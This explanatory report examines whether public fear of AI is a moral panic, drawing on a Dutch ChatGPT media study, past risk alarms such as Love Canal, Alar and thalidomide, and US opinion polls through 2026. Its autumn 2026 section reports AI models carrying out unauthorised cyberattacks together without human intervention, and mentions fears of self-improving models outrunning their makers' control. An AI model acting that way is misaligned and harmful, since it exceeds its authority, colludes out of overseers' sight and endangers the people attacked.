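Since 2023, some of the fears that Grady and Castro discussed have held up much better than others. They called talk of imminent mass unemployment hyperbolic, and they noted that the news site Vice had misreported research on the subject. Vice wrote that AI would affect the jobs of 80% of American workers, when the research had said that about 80% could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected. Mass unemployment has not happened. *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026), a review of research on AI in work, education and ethics, concludes that AI is changing many jobs and that the evidence justifies neither complacency nor the belief that redundancy is inevitable.

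Grady and Castro's argument was weaker on chatbots and suicide. When a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after talking to a chatbot, they compared the story to the old claims about novels. Several families have since sued chatbot companies over the deaths of relatives, including teenagers, who had confided in the software. The lawsuits do not prove that chatbots caused the deaths, but unlike a novel, a chatbot answers the person who confides in it, so the comparison does little to show whether chatbots contribute to suicide.

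Other fears remain unresolved. Grady and Castro mocked a prediction that humans might no longer run the American presidential race by 2028, but nobody can check that prediction yet. They also doubted that AI could threaten humanity any time soon, partly because they thought ChatGPT could only parrot what people had already written. AI systems can now prove new theorems, so that description no longer fits them.

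Public fear has not followed the cycle either. More than three years after Grady and Castro wrote, many more people had used generative AI, and Americans were more worried about it. A government that had followed their advice would still be waiting and could not tell whether the peak had passed.

### What Dutch readers made of ChatGPT in 2023

Dubèl and colleagues tried to observe a technology panic from its beginning. They preregistered predictions that coverage of ChatGPT in the Netherlands would grow and turn more negative, and that the public would follow.

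The researchers collected 2,056 articles mentioning ChatGPT that eleven Dutch news titles published in print or online between January and October 2023. Software translated each sentence that named ChatGPT into English and rated it as positive, neutral or negative towards ChatGPT. Its ratings of 100 randomly chosen sentences agreed well with a human reader's. An article's score was its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones.

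A panel of Dutch adults answered questions four times over the same months. All of them said whether they had heard of ChatGPT, and those who had heard of it rated how much it would affect society, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal), and whether it would make society worse (1) or better (7).

| Months in 2023 | People in the panel | Had heard of ChatGPT | Average size of expected effect | Average rating, worse to better |
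|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 1,212 | 56% | 4.83 | 3.58 |
| March–April | 1,083 | 73% | 5.17 | 3.32 |
| July–August | 910 | 84% | 5.09 | 3.54 |
| September–October | 750 | 88% | 5.11 | 3.59 |

To link the two sets of data, Dubèl and colleagues estimated how much ChatGPT coverage each person had seen. For each outlet, they multiplied the number of days a week the person usually read it by the number of articles it had published on ChatGPT in the previous four weeks, then added up the results.

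News spread awareness. Among people who had not yet heard of ChatGPT, the researchers' model predicted that 54% of those with high exposure would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with low exposure. (High and low here mean one standard deviation, a usual measure of spread, above and below the average.)

The test on ChatGPT found no sign of a panic in the press. The number of articles rose at first and then fell, and the average tone stayed flat. The share of negative sentences fell slightly while the share of neutral ones grew.

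The public did not turn against ChatGPT either. In the researchers' model, views of its effect on society became slightly more positive over time. People who had seen more negative coverage did not become more negative, and those who had seen more coverage with a strong tone did not expect a larger effect.

The averages in the table show that between winter and spring, people came to expect a larger and worse effect, as a theory of panic predicts. By autumn, their rating of how good or bad the effect would be had returned to where it began. The model misses the early drop because it predicts each person's answer from their previous one, so it can only start with the second survey. That spring, Italy banned ChatGPT, and more than 25,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The dip may have been a small swing in response to such news, or it may have come from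 a change in who was answering, because each survey added people who had only just heard of ChatGPT.

Dubèl and colleagues offer several explanations for the absence of a moral panic over ChatGPT. It may have seemed more of a threat to skilled workers than to the vulnerable groups that past panics mostly concerned. Journalists and politicians may have learned to handle new technology more calmly. The panic may also have been delayed, because panics usually centre on children and few children were using chatbots in 2023. The later lawsuits over teenagers fit this last explanation best, though they do not establish whether the concern they aroused was excessive.

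#### How far the result reaches

The study covers one country in one year, before the backlash against AI companies in 2025 and 2026, so officials cannot use it to judge whether that backlash was a panic. The panel was not a random sample, and people who join online panels may be unusually open to technology. Asking people about ChatGPT four times may also have made some of them notice it.

The lack of a link between coverage and attitudes is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dubèl and colleagues asked people about their usual reading only once, at the start, and did not know which articles anyone had read. They also did not analyse television or social media content. They note that they could not test the claim that news media drive moral panics, because they found no panic to explain.

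The ChatGPT study could rule out a moral panic without measuring how dangerous ChatGPT was, because concern had not grown, and growing concern is the first criterion. If concern had soared, identifying a panic would have required knowing how much concern ChatGPT deserved.

### Out of proportion to what?

The main objection to the concept of moral panic is that it requires a reaction to be disproportionate to the threat. If a sociologist calls a reaction disproportionate, someone can reply that the threat is bigger than the sociologist thinks. Without a measure of the threat that does not depend on the sociologist's opinion, calling the reaction a moral panic assumes that it is disproportionate without showing it.

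Garland gives an example in which the facts were easy to count. In February 2007, a series of shootings of teenagers in London set off national soul-searching, and the Prime Minister, Tony Blair, asked people not to treat the deaths as a metaphor for British society. The New York Times noted that murders and gun crime were falling. Garland adds in a footnote that this was true of the previous year, but that murders had risen over two decades. So whether the public had overreacted depended partly on the period chosen.

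Moral judgements are harder still to assess, because nobody can measure how wrong something is. Some critics conclude that analysts only compare a reaction with their own picture of the world. Slačálek argues in *Morální panika a její kritici*, a Czech review of the debate, that science cannot determine what a proportionate response would be. Garland takes a middle position. He thinks researchers can establish how often something happens and how much damage it does, but people will go on disagreeing about how much it matters morally.

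Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, defends the disproportionality criterion against critics who hold that concern and threat have no common unit. Some of these critics also argue that the alarm over LSD in the 1960s was a reasonable response to the danger. Goode points out that this is inconsistent, since calling a response reasonable is itself a judgement of proportion.

Goode's own method is to compare reactions to different harms. In 1966 the head of a New Jersey drug commission called LSD a greater threat to the country than the Vietnam War. The claim in a 1967 study that LSD damaged chromosomes made headlines, but a careful refutation in 1971 got much less attention. Alcohol certainly harms unborn children and can cause hallucinations, but it aroused far less outrage. Goode also lists warning signs of a disproportionate reaction, such as false horror stories, extreme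 language and rare outcomes that people describe as typical.

The comparison shows that at least one of the two reactions was wrong, but not which one. The public may have worried too much about LSD or too little about alcohol, and an official would respond to those errors in opposite ways. The warning signs are also imperfect, because people can tell false stories and use extreme language about real dangers too.

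Analysts sometimes find that they have misjudged the threat. Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics, began a study of child pornography on the internet expecting to show that people exaggerated the problem. He found so much material, and it was so much worse than he had imagined, that he tried to raise public concern instead.

Garland also suspects that sociologists rarely use the label "moral panic" when they share the worry. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the reaction seemed to meet every criterion, but leading researchers on moral panics declined to call it one. They did not yet know how great the danger was, and Garland thinks they were also unwilling to say so to grieving people. Books describing the reaction as a panic appeared some years later.

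He contrasts panic with denial, in which people stay silent about something that ought to disturb them. He notes that researchers have studied both but have no category for a reaction that was about right. Anyone who calls a reaction excessive must have some idea of what the right one would have been, but few say what it is.

The debate over AI and human extinction shows how much depends on this unstated standard. *Are the robots taking over?* (Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain, 2024) describes "mass hysteria" about a robot doomsday and cites the signatures on the open letter, which asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. It supports the charge with forecasts that put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 0.38%, according to people with a record of accurate forecasting, and at 3%, according to AI experts. In a world of eight billion people, a 3% chance of extinction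 is equivalent, on average, to 240 million deaths, and even 0.38% comes to about 30 million. A six-month pause could reasonably seem too little to someone who accepted the forecasts and too much to someone who thought they were guesswork.

### The label and the criteria in 2026

Some scholars use the concept of moral panic to argue that AI governance should be based on evidence. *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* recommends that regulators focus on observable faults, such as biased results, data of unclear origin and confusion over who is responsible, and pair each with a remedy such as an independent audit. It calls the fear of extinction "clearly exaggerated" but does not estimate the risk. It accepts that such fears draw attention to what is at stake.

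The article's comparison of the two outlooks lists among the worries of moral panic that facial recognition systems misidentify people because of their race. That fault is documented, and similar worries appear under the pragmatic outlook along with a remedy. The comparison therefore separates people who propose solutions from people who only complain, largely regardless of whether the complaint is exaggerated. A regulator who relied on it could dismiss an accurate complaint because the person making it offered no remedy.

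*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* uses the history more cautiously. It notes that portable cameras and drones repeatedly raised alarm about privacy before people accepted them, and suggests that at least some current worries about AI could fade in the same way.

Commentators tend to be less careful. In his September 2026 column *AI moral panic demands leadership, not pandering* in The Alpena News, Josh Hammer compared fear of AI to the Salem witch trials and praised President Trump for calling it a "hoax", but gave no estimate of the risk from AI. To show that opinion had changed suddenly, he compared a December 2025 poll about data centres with a new one in which 63% of Americans said that AI could destroy humanity, but the two polls asked different questions. His case for leadership does not depend on calling the fear a moral panic. He quoted the eighteenth-century politician Edmund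 Burke, who argued that representatives owe voters their own judgement as well as their effort, and that principle applies whether the voters are right or wrong.

American opinion in 2026 meets some of the five criteria much better than others. It clearly meets the concern criterion, because concern has risen steeply in Pew's surveys since 2021.

The boycotts of ChatGPT and the local campaigns against data centres show hostility, but their targets are unusual. Cohen thought a successful panic needs an enemy who is easy to denounce and has little power. He used this to explain why the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager stabbed by white youths in London in 1993, never led to a full moral panic. An inquiry blamed institutional racism in the police, but the police could defend themselves and had powerful newspapers on their side. AI companies can also defend themselves, with far more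 money than the mods and rockers had. Some of their leaders share the alarm. Hammer complained that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk were calling on the industry to slow down.

Consensus is broad but incomplete. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans told the pollsters that AI could destroy humanity, and Hammer noted that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon had spoken against AI at the same event. But the president disagreed with them, and about a third of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm.

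Garland argued that panics in which nearly everyone agrees had become rare because more people can now publish a reply, and that conflicts between opposing social groups were replacing them. *Social media and moral panics* argues that online platforms on balance make panics more likely, and disputes that they calm alarms by letting more people speak. Neither account fits AI well, since the main disagreement does not follow party lines.

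Of the criteria for a moral panic, the long-term trend fits volatility worst, because concern about AI has grown over five years. The jump in autumn 2026 looks more like an eruption, but only later polls can show whether it subsides. A quick fall would be weak evidence that the fear was excessive, just as the quick fall in concern about guns after the Uvalde shooting was.

Whether public alarm about AI is disproportionate depends on the specific claim. The claim that AI would affect the jobs of 80% of workers was an exaggeration that anyone could check against the original research. The complaint that strangers could generate pictures from Instagram users' photos was accurate. The claim that AI might destroy humanity has no past record to check against, and the people who build AI disagree about it. Because one person may hold all three beliefs and voice them in a single angry post, officials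 will learn more by examining the evidence for each claim than by asking whether the public is panicking about AI.

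## Past public alarms about risk and how they turned out

Checking the claims in a public alarm takes time, but researchers have had decades to do it for some alarms of the last century. Often part of the alarm proved right and part wrong, and the short versions people remember leave that out.

### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the land to the local school board for one dollar. A school, a playground and more than 200 houses soon stood on or near the site.

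Love Canal overflowed in 1976 after several unusually wet years, and the local press began to report burnt children, sickening smells and black sludge. Kuran and Sunstein treat what followed as an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a fear seem more plausible. Officials ordered tests, which found low levels of cancer-causing chemicals in basements near the dump. In early 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed the finding but said the levels were not threatening.

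That reassured few people. Lois Gibbs, a housewife who had read the newspaper stories, went door to door with a petition and became president of the homeowners' association. She urged residents to report every suspected abnormality to doctors and officials, even a few extra pimples. Reports gathered this way would probably have risen even if no one had become sicker.

In August 1978 New York's health commissioner declared an emergency at Love Canal and sought to move 25 pregnant women and children under two out of the area. The remaining residents asked why their health mattered less. President Carter declared a federal emergency within days, and Governor Hugh Carey, who was running for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families.

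The health studies that spread the alarm about Love Canal nationally were poor. In early 1979 Congress heard claims of very high rates of miscarriage and nervous breakdown, based on data that other scientists discredited two years later. A study for the Justice Department then found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Someone leaked it before the EPA's reviewers had examined it, and the New York Times put it on the front page in May 1980. *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009) reports that the study had no control group, tested volunteers, and did not conceal from the laboratory whose samples it was testing. A better study compared residents with people from another neighbourhood in the same county and found no excess of abnormalities.

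A panel that Carey had appointed endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but its findings changed little. In May 1980 residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. In polls, 80% of Americans wanted prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up such sites. The EPA had begun drafting such a law before the publicity, but Kuran and Sunstein think the publicity was crucial to its passage.

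By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the money could have saved many more lives elsewhere, at a time when tobacco killed about 400,000 Americans a year. They say it "remains unproven" that the site ever posed a significant risk to anyone.

#### What later studies found

Kuran and Sunstein relied on the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997) for the claim that follow-up studies had found no abnormal health trends. The council campaigns against fears it considers groundless. Better evidence came after Kuran and Sunstein wrote. Starting in 1996, New York's health department traced 6,181 former residents it had interviewed between 1978 and 1982.

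*Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) compared the number of deaths among former residents with the number expected from the death rates for people of the same age and sex in the rest of New York State, excluding New York City. Their 2009 paper did the same for cancer. A ratio of 1 means the actual and expected numbers were the same.

| Outcome, 1979–1996 | Ratio to the rest of the state | Range of uncertainty (95%) |
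|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 1.04 | 0.96–1.12 |
| Deaths from heart attack | 1.39 | 1.16–1.66 |
| Deaths from injury and poisoning | 1.41 | 1.08–1.81 |
| All cancers | 0.95 | 0.83–1.05 |
| Bladder cancer | 1.44 | 0.91–2.16 |
| Kidney cancer | 1.48 | 0.76–2.58 |

Overall, residents died and developed cancer about as often as other people did. The excess of heart attacks disappeared when the researchers compared residents with the rest of Niagara County, so it may reflect something about the region. The excess of deaths from injury remained and was largest among women. The researchers could not rule out stress as a cause. If stress did contribute, some of the harm may have come from the alarm and the evacuation.

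The bladder and kidney results could be due to chance, but other studies have linked both cancers to chemicals like those in the canal. The researchers had no data on deaths before 1978 or cancers before 1979, and they could only estimate exposure from where and when each person had lived. Half of the people in the cancer study were 30 or younger when it began, so many cancers may have appeared after it ended.

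The evidence on births is less reassuring. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* (Austin et al., 2011) covers 1,799 births to 980 women from the area. Babies born there before the relocation were more likely to be premature than babies elsewhere in the state, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Boys born between 1983 and 1996 had more birth defects than expected, but chance could explain that difference.

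Austin and colleagues also describe tests on stored blood that the state had collected while residents lived near the canal. Most samples contained three of the eight chemicals tested for, and people who had lived closest to the canal had higher levels of two of them. Kuran and Sunstein had questioned whether any contamination had occurred.

People read the state's results in opposite ways. Reason's *Love Canal, Three Decades Later* relied mostly on the totals and concluded that former residents were not especially prone to early death, cancer or birth defects. The Center for Health, Environment and Justice, the campaign group that Gibbs went on to found, replied to the state with *The Final White Wash at Love Canal*, which relied mostly on particular illnesses and cited higher rates of birth defects and of bladder and kidney cancer.

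Kuran and Sunstein were right that the studies on the front pages were bad, and nothing since has shown that Love Canal caused many deaths. But residents did absorb chemicals from the site, and some of their babies were probably born too early because of it. The value of Superfund is a separate question, since it covers waste sites across the country. Clapp (2009), in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, notes that the hearings that led to the law also followed similar cases in other communities.

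### Alar

The dispute over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, was mainly about the size of the risk. About 1% of Alar is a substance called UDMH. In January 1989, early results from a study by the manufacturer, Uniroyal, showed more tumours than usual in rodents given high doses of UDMH, but no increase in rodents given moderate amounts of Alar. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, extrapolated from these results to estimate that 4,700 to 6,200 preschool children would get cancer, or about one in 4,200 of those exposed.

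The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the estimate in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. Schools took apples off their menus, and one caller asked officials whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. The group had planned for the story to reach people through many outlets at once and "achieve a life of its own".

The EPA estimated the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the campaigners' figure. If the campaigners were right about the number of exposed children, the EPA's later estimate implies about 90 cancers instead of more than 5,000. A United Nations panel thought even that estimate was too high. Other scientists still defended the alarm as sound in 1998, and when apple growers sued over the broadcast, the court ruled that the growers could not prove its statements false.

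Growers in Washington State alone lost at least $125 million in six months. The EPA published its first correction of the flawed estimate before Uniroyal stopped selling Alar in the United States, but the correction could not undo the market reaction. Shoppers had already stopped buying apples, and growers had asked Uniroyal to withdraw Alar.

### Germany's nuclear exit

An alarm over a real disaster can still lead to a harmful response. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, Germany immediately shut almost half of its nuclear plants and planned to close the rest by 2022. Coal plants and imported electricity filled most of the gap.

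Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) describes a working paper in which three economists estimated that the extra air pollution from Germany's nuclear phaseout killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the phaseout's total cost at about $12 billion a year. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reported that $8.7 billion of this came from the pollution, or nearly $8 million for each death.

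The figure of 1,100 deaths is a model estimate, so nobody can identify the people who died. One of the economists explained the method in emLab's *Out of phase*. They trained a computer program on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each German plant's hourly electricity output, then compared predictions with and without the closures. The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha), gave a lower cost estimate of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. It concluded that officials would have had to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the exit worthwhile.

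Fukushima was only one cause of Germany's exit from nuclear power. In 2002 Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power, and a later government had extended the life of the plants months before the accident. The alarm therefore brought back an older policy that many Germans had long supported, and only part of the cost of the exit is due to the sudden reaction.

Air pollution rarely causes sudden public alarm because its victims are scattered and nobody can say which deaths it caused. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, cites a World Health Organization estimate that fine particles kill seven million people a year, and warns that the focus on nuclear risk after Fukushima may have drawn attention away from this larger toll. A regulator who responds only to the danger people are angry about may increase another they hardly notice.

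Kuran and Sunstein suspect the same thing happened after TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing 230 people. Rumours of terrorism led to new airport security measures that cost taxpayers about $400 million a year, although none of the evidence pointed to a bomb or a missile. Delays and higher fares may have led some people to drive, which is far more dangerous, but Kuran and Sunstein do not estimate how many did.

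Public fear can also be blamed for changes it did not cause. Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that by late 1975 US power companies had already deferred 122 of 191 planned nuclear plants and cancelled nine, mostly because of rising costs and slower growth in demand. Some critics nonetheless argue that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island stopped the United States from building nuclear plants.

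### Thalidomide

The alarm over thalidomide led to lasting protection. A West German company began selling the drug in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. In 1961 Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney independently linked it to severe limb defects in newborns. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide.

Americans escaped most of the harm from thalidomide because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence of safety and never approved the drug. Most Americans learned of this only in July 1962, when the Washington Post reported it on its front page. Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying to pass a drug bill for some time with little success. Congress passed a version of it within three months of the Post's story, and President Kennedy signed it that October.

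Under the old law, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within a set period. The 1962 law made companies wait for approval and prove in well-controlled studies that a drug worked. It also required them to report harmful side effects and strengthened the rules on patients' consent to drug trials.

The public was right that thalidomide was dangerous, but the best-known requirement of the law that followed, proof of effectiveness, did not address the danger. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so that requirement would not have kept it off the market, and Kelsey had blocked it under the old safety rules. Kefauver used the alarm to pass reforms he already wanted, much as an availability entrepreneur would. Those reforms have lasted more than sixty years. Critics argue that requiring proof of effectiveness delays useful drugs, and patients who die waiting for one are as hard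 to identify as people who die from polluted air.

### How often alarms prove false

Four or five famous cases cannot show how often alarms are false. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) found 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the suspected risk did not exist. The following totals come from adding up the entries in the full list, which Hansen and Tickner published later.

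| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Love Canal |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would create another | 6 | Alar |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

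Only 4 of the 88 cases (under 5%) were false alarms by this definition, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that regulators worry too much about overreacting. But more than a third of the cases are unresolved, and the share of false alarms would be much higher if most of those turned out to be harmless. Among the 32 cases the researchers classified as either real or false, one in eight was false.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the researchers who looked for false alarms called many uncertain risks real without evidence of harm. In some cases, they treated an assumption that children swallowed contaminated soil as proof that dioxin, a toxic chemical, was a real danger. If Cox is right, their method would find few false alarms even if there were many.

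Their category of real risks also indicates little about the size of a risk, because it requires only a hazard and people or wildlife exposed to it. They classified acid rain as real because it had damaged some sensitive mountain forests, although the critics had complained that the public feared much wider damage. Love Canal meets the same criteria, and so could any scare that exaggerates a small danger sixtyfold.

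The study does not count the fear that the MMR vaccine caused autism as a false alarm, because no government restricted the vaccine. A regulator who wants to know whether public alarm is good evidence of risk would count it as one. The fear began with a 1998 paper on 12 children, which larger studies contradicted and 10 of its 13 authors partly retracted. Meanwhile, British parents vaccinated fewer of their children.

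However, the public played little part in most of the four cases that Hansen and colleagues accepted. Scientists raised the alarm over saccharin after it caused cancer in rats, and the Department of Agriculture overestimated the risk that a corn disease would return. Regulators hesitated over food irradiation after animal studies, and consumers stayed wary even after international reviews found it safe.

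Swine flu was the costliest of the four. In 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that killed tens of millions in 1918, and one of them died. President Ford's experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. Officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because a rare nerve disease was more common among them. The epidemic never came, and the programme cost more than $100 million, plus another $83 million in compensation claims. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision may have been reasonable, given how many people a real epidemic could have killed.

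#### What lists of alarms leave out

The 88 cases came mostly from a few books by critics of regulation. Kuran and Sunstein took much of their account of Love Canal and Alar from the same books, so their agreement with those critics is weaker support than it looks. The European Environment Agency's first volume on early warnings had the opposite bias, because it covered only dangers that governments had ignored.

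In the invented example of 1,000 failures, outrage followed 80 of the 100 serious ones and 360 of the 900 minor ones. An author writing about unfounded scares will choose from the 360, and one writing about ignored warnings will choose from the 20 serious failures that caused no outrage. Both can fill a book with true stories and reach opposite conclusions about how much to trust the public. Neither will write about the 540 minor failures that people sensibly ignored.

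The 20 misses are also the hardest to find. A false scare leaves headlines, hearings and lawsuits, while a danger that nobody noticed may leave only a slightly higher death rate. Some of these dangers may never be discovered, and so never enter the record.

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University reduced one of these biases by taking 31 cases from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had chosen for being controversial. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a Resources review of his book, reports that 18 of the warnings, including the one about thalidomide, were valid and 13 were not. His sample still leaves out hazards that caused no controversy, so it cannot show how many serious dangers the public missed.

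### What separated sound alarms from false ones

Mazur found that warnings that journalists or campaigners had hyped were as likely to be valid as those that received routine coverage. Unusual publicity alone therefore gave regulators no reason to think a warning more or less likely to be true.

Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from officials or campaigners, and when they did not appear amid other health scares. Exceptions included Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT in her 1962 book *Silent Spring* and the swine flu alarm. Carson was a writer working outside any research institution, and the public was already worried by other scares. The swine flu alarm came from the government's own experts.

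Independent measurement helps to explain which claims held up. Lenz and McBride saw the same rare injury on different continents, and both traced it to thalidomide, which the mothers had taken. At Love Canal, inspectors could measure chemicals in basement air and trace them to the dump, but the claims about miscarriages and chromosome damage rested on studies that failed when other scientists checked them. Campaigners estimated the risk from Alar by extrapolating from unfinished animal tests, and the EPA reached a much lower figure from the same kind of evidence. The swine flu virus was real, but nobody could check the forecast of an epidemic in time.

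Officials can often find out quickly whether someone has measured a hazard and traced its source, but learning whether a finding holds up under review takes much longer. In 1978 New York relocated the families closest to Love Canal after inspectors found chemicals in nearby homes. When Carter ordered the much larger relocation in 1980, the chromosome study was front-page news and its flaws were not yet widely known. The finding about premature births, the best reason to think that some residents were harmed, appeared 31 years later.

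## What repeated surveys show about swings in opinion on AI

Pollsters have asked Americans the same questions about AI for several years, so an official can work out how far opinion has moved and roughly when. Nobody can yet say how much of the alarm over AI is right, a judgment that took decades in the case of Love Canal.

### The slow trend

In Pew's surveys, concern about AI outweighed excitement by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. Other polls suggest that opinion did not move steadily in between.

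Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40% answered "more harm" in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. An official who compared only 2025 and 2026 would think opinion was worsening fast, though it had barely changed since 2023. Adults under 30 are the exception, with 30% answering "more harm" in 2023 and 47% in 2026.

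Three other series help date the change. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) first asked about AI's harm and good in daily life, and Quinnipiac repeated the question in March 2026 for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and again that September. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) reports three rounds of a question about whether programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked twice in 2026 what effect people expected AI to have on the country over the next decade.

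| Survey | Date | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: harm or good in daily life | April 2025 | 44% | 38% |
| | March 2026 | 55% | 34% |
| | September 2026 | 53% | 34% |
| Napolitan: bad or good for America | June 2023 | 34% | 35% |
| | July 2025 | 28% | 48% |
| | December 2025 | 40% | 41% |
| Annenberg: effect on the country | February–March 2026 | 39% | 18% |
| | June–July 2026 | 39% | 18% |

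The surveys use different questions, so the dates are approximate, but their results fit together fairly well. Opinion seems to have improved between 2023 and mid-2025, worsened sharply over the next several months, and levelled off by spring 2026. The drop in the Napolitan poll took five months at most, which is fast enough to count as a swing, although the poll doesn't show what caused it.

Americans became more pessimistic about AI as more of them used it. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% over eleven months. In the same period, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points, and the share expecting it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%.

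The two parties have also swapped positions on AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans. By June 2026, Pew found that 56% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 49% of Republicans. The gap is wider on the fear that AI will end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry about this has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives has barely moved (45% to 44%). A national average can therefore rise slowly because only one side has changed its mind.

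### September and October 2026

The sharpest recent movement came in autumn 2026 and began with people inside the industry. OpenAI's models had recently carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, working together without human intervention. Then an Anthropic employee resigned and posted a statement that industry leaders were "gambling with our lives". Days later, on Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI companies must slow how quickly they make their models more capable, because models that improve themselves could improve faster than their makers' ability to control them. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that Musk and Altman, who runs Anthropic's closest rival, OpenAI, endorsed the call the same day.

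According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Amodei wanted leading companies to let outside evaluators work in their offices with badges and company laptops, and Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this. He also called for government regulation and co-operation between countries, including authoritarian ones. Altman said pacing did not mean stopping. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a co-ordinated slowdown.

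Between 13 and 15 September, the polling firm Public First asked Americans, on behalf of the news site Politico, how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. The widely quoted result was that 63% saw a risk. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report in Chinese by the Russian state news agency, gave the breakdown. Some 17% thought it almost certain and 46% called the risk large or moderate, while another 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none. The 63% therefore combined people who expected catastrophe with people who thought it a moderate possibility. The poll also could not show that fear had jumped, because a single poll provides no earlier answer for comparison.

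President Trump disagreed, calling the warnings a "hoax" and arguing that a slowdown would give China an advantage. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that on 29 September he met technology executives, including Zuckerberg and Musk, at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. He argued that AI companies should "self-regulate" and signed an executive order renaming AI "Super Intelligence".

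Two days later Navigator Research, an American polling organisation, began a survey that appeared to show a rebound. Navigator measures net favourability, the percentage with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) gives the September figures, and *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (Navigator Research, 2026) gives the October ones.

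| Net favourability of AI | December 2025 | September 2026 | 1–5 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | +8 | −9 | +1 |
| Republicans | +17 | −1 | +15 |
| Men aged 55 and over | +10 | −10 | +12 |

The survey dates do not fit well with the idea that the essay frightened people and the summit calmed them down. Navigator's file of September results is dated 14 September, two days after the essay appeared, so many respondents had probably answered before they could have heard of it. Much of the fall from +8 to −9 may have built up over the nine months since December. The October rise is easier to date and could be due to chance, the president's influence, or the passing of the bad news.

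### How much of the rise could be chance

Net favourability moves more than the favourable and unfavourable shares used to calculate it. If one person in a hundred switches from an unfavourable view to a favourable one, the favourable share rises by one point and net favourability by two. Sampling error roughly doubles for the same reason. Each Navigator wave has about 1,000 interviews (Navigator Research, 2026). For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error is about 3 points on a share near 50% and about 6 points on net favourability. The change between two waves is subject to sampling error from both. Because these errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the margin grows by a factor of √2 to a little over 8 points.

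The exact formula, with F for the favourable share, U for the unfavourable share, N for F − U and n for the number of people in each wave, is:

margin for a change = 1.96 × √[(F₁ + U₁ − N₁²)/n₁ + (F₂ + U₂ − N₂²)/n₂]

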